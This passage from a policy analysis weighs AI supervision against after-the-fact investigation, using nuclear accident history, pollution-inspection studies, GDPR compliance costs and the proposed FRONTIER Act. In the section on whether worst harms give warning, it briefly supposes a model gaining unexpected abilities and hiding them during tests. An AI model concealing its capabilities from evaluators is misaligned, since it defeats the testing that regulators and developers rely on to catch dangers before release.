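The supervisor would first have had to hear about the problem. Suppose officials had met OpenAI's staff once a week for the six weeks before the attack. If each meeting had a 30% chance of someone mentioning the problem, officials would have had about an 88% chance of hearing about it in time. With a 5% chance per meeting, that falls to about 26%. The lower figure may be more realistic, because OpenAI's own managers did not understand how serious the problem was. Verifiers would also depend on employees being willing to talk, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections.

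Other incidents would have been harder for any of these regimes to catch. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, so until then its staff could not have told a supervisor about it. Someone would have had to search the logs to find it sooner.

### Do the worst harms give warning?

If small accidents usually come before large ones, governments can wait, investigate the small ones and write rules for dangers they understand. The history of nuclear power partly supports this view. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

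But the warning didn't prevent the accident. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send new instructions to other plants, but the company hadn't sent them. The federal regulator also knew about the first event and didn't pass on the lesson. Similarly, the warnings reached OpenAI six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Both cases suggest that warnings often exist inside a company before anyone outside has been hurt. An investigator who waits for harm would find them too late, but a supervisor who received them would still have to recognise their importance.

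Some harms may occur without a smaller incident first to warn regulators. A person who used a model to build a biological weapon might succeed on the first attempt. A model might also gain the unexpected abilities that worried Anderljung and colleagues, and hide them during tests. Regulators have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how common such cases would be. People who expect them have good reason to want checks before release, while people who think accidents will remain small and visible can reasonably prefer to investigate only after one happens.

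### Can officials' discretion be controlled?

Wills admits that supervisors might act arbitrarily, favour the industry or interfere too much, and that companies might not know what the rules require. These risks will alarm anyone who fears a vindictive government, but rejecting supervision would leave agencies' existing powers in place. The FTC used an ordinary investigative power against Media Matters, and the Pentagon used its power over suppliers against Anthropic.

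Discretion also has benefits, which a second experiment in Gujarat measured. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2018 that doubling the rate of pollution inspections at some factories, with the extra visits assigned at random, improved compliance only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors were much better at finding the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated that each visit the inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This is good evidence that officials use local knowledge well, but the inspectors were choosing among hundreds of factories. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a supervisor could watch them all and would gain less from discretion over which to inspect. The study also did not examine whether officials were punishing critics.

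A law can give officials wide access to information and much narrower power to act on it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would make a baseless suspension hard to sustain. They would protect labs less against informal pressure, because a supervisor can burden a lab with repeated questions without ever issuing an order.

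### What would compliance cost smaller developers?

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that regulation can hurt small companies. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated in 2022 that the law had driven out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% soon after the law took effect in 2018. The market became more concentrated as Google's share grew.

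However, the GDPR applies to businesses of almost any size, while most proposals for AI labs exempt small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exclude nearly every start-up, so the objection applies mainly to companies that are large enough to be covered but still trying to catch up. A compliance team of 50 people, at $400,000 each, would cost $20 million a year, which is 2% of a $1 billion budget but 0.1% of a $20 billion one. Leading labs may also have such a team already, because the laws that pass tend to be based on their existing practices.

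Who is exempt can also change. The FRONTIER Act's basic duties are to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. They would apply to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue or spending. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross that threshold unless officials use their power under the bill to raise it.

An article from LawAI proposes delaying some rules until AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In its example, a ban on exporting certain risky models would begin only after an official certified that an automated tool could identify them for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of 1% or less. Cheaper compliance could reduce the advantage of companies with large legal departments, but it would not shorten a compulsory waiting period before release. A tool might also arrive after the danger it was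 meant to control, and an official who disliked the rule could avoid certifying any tool.
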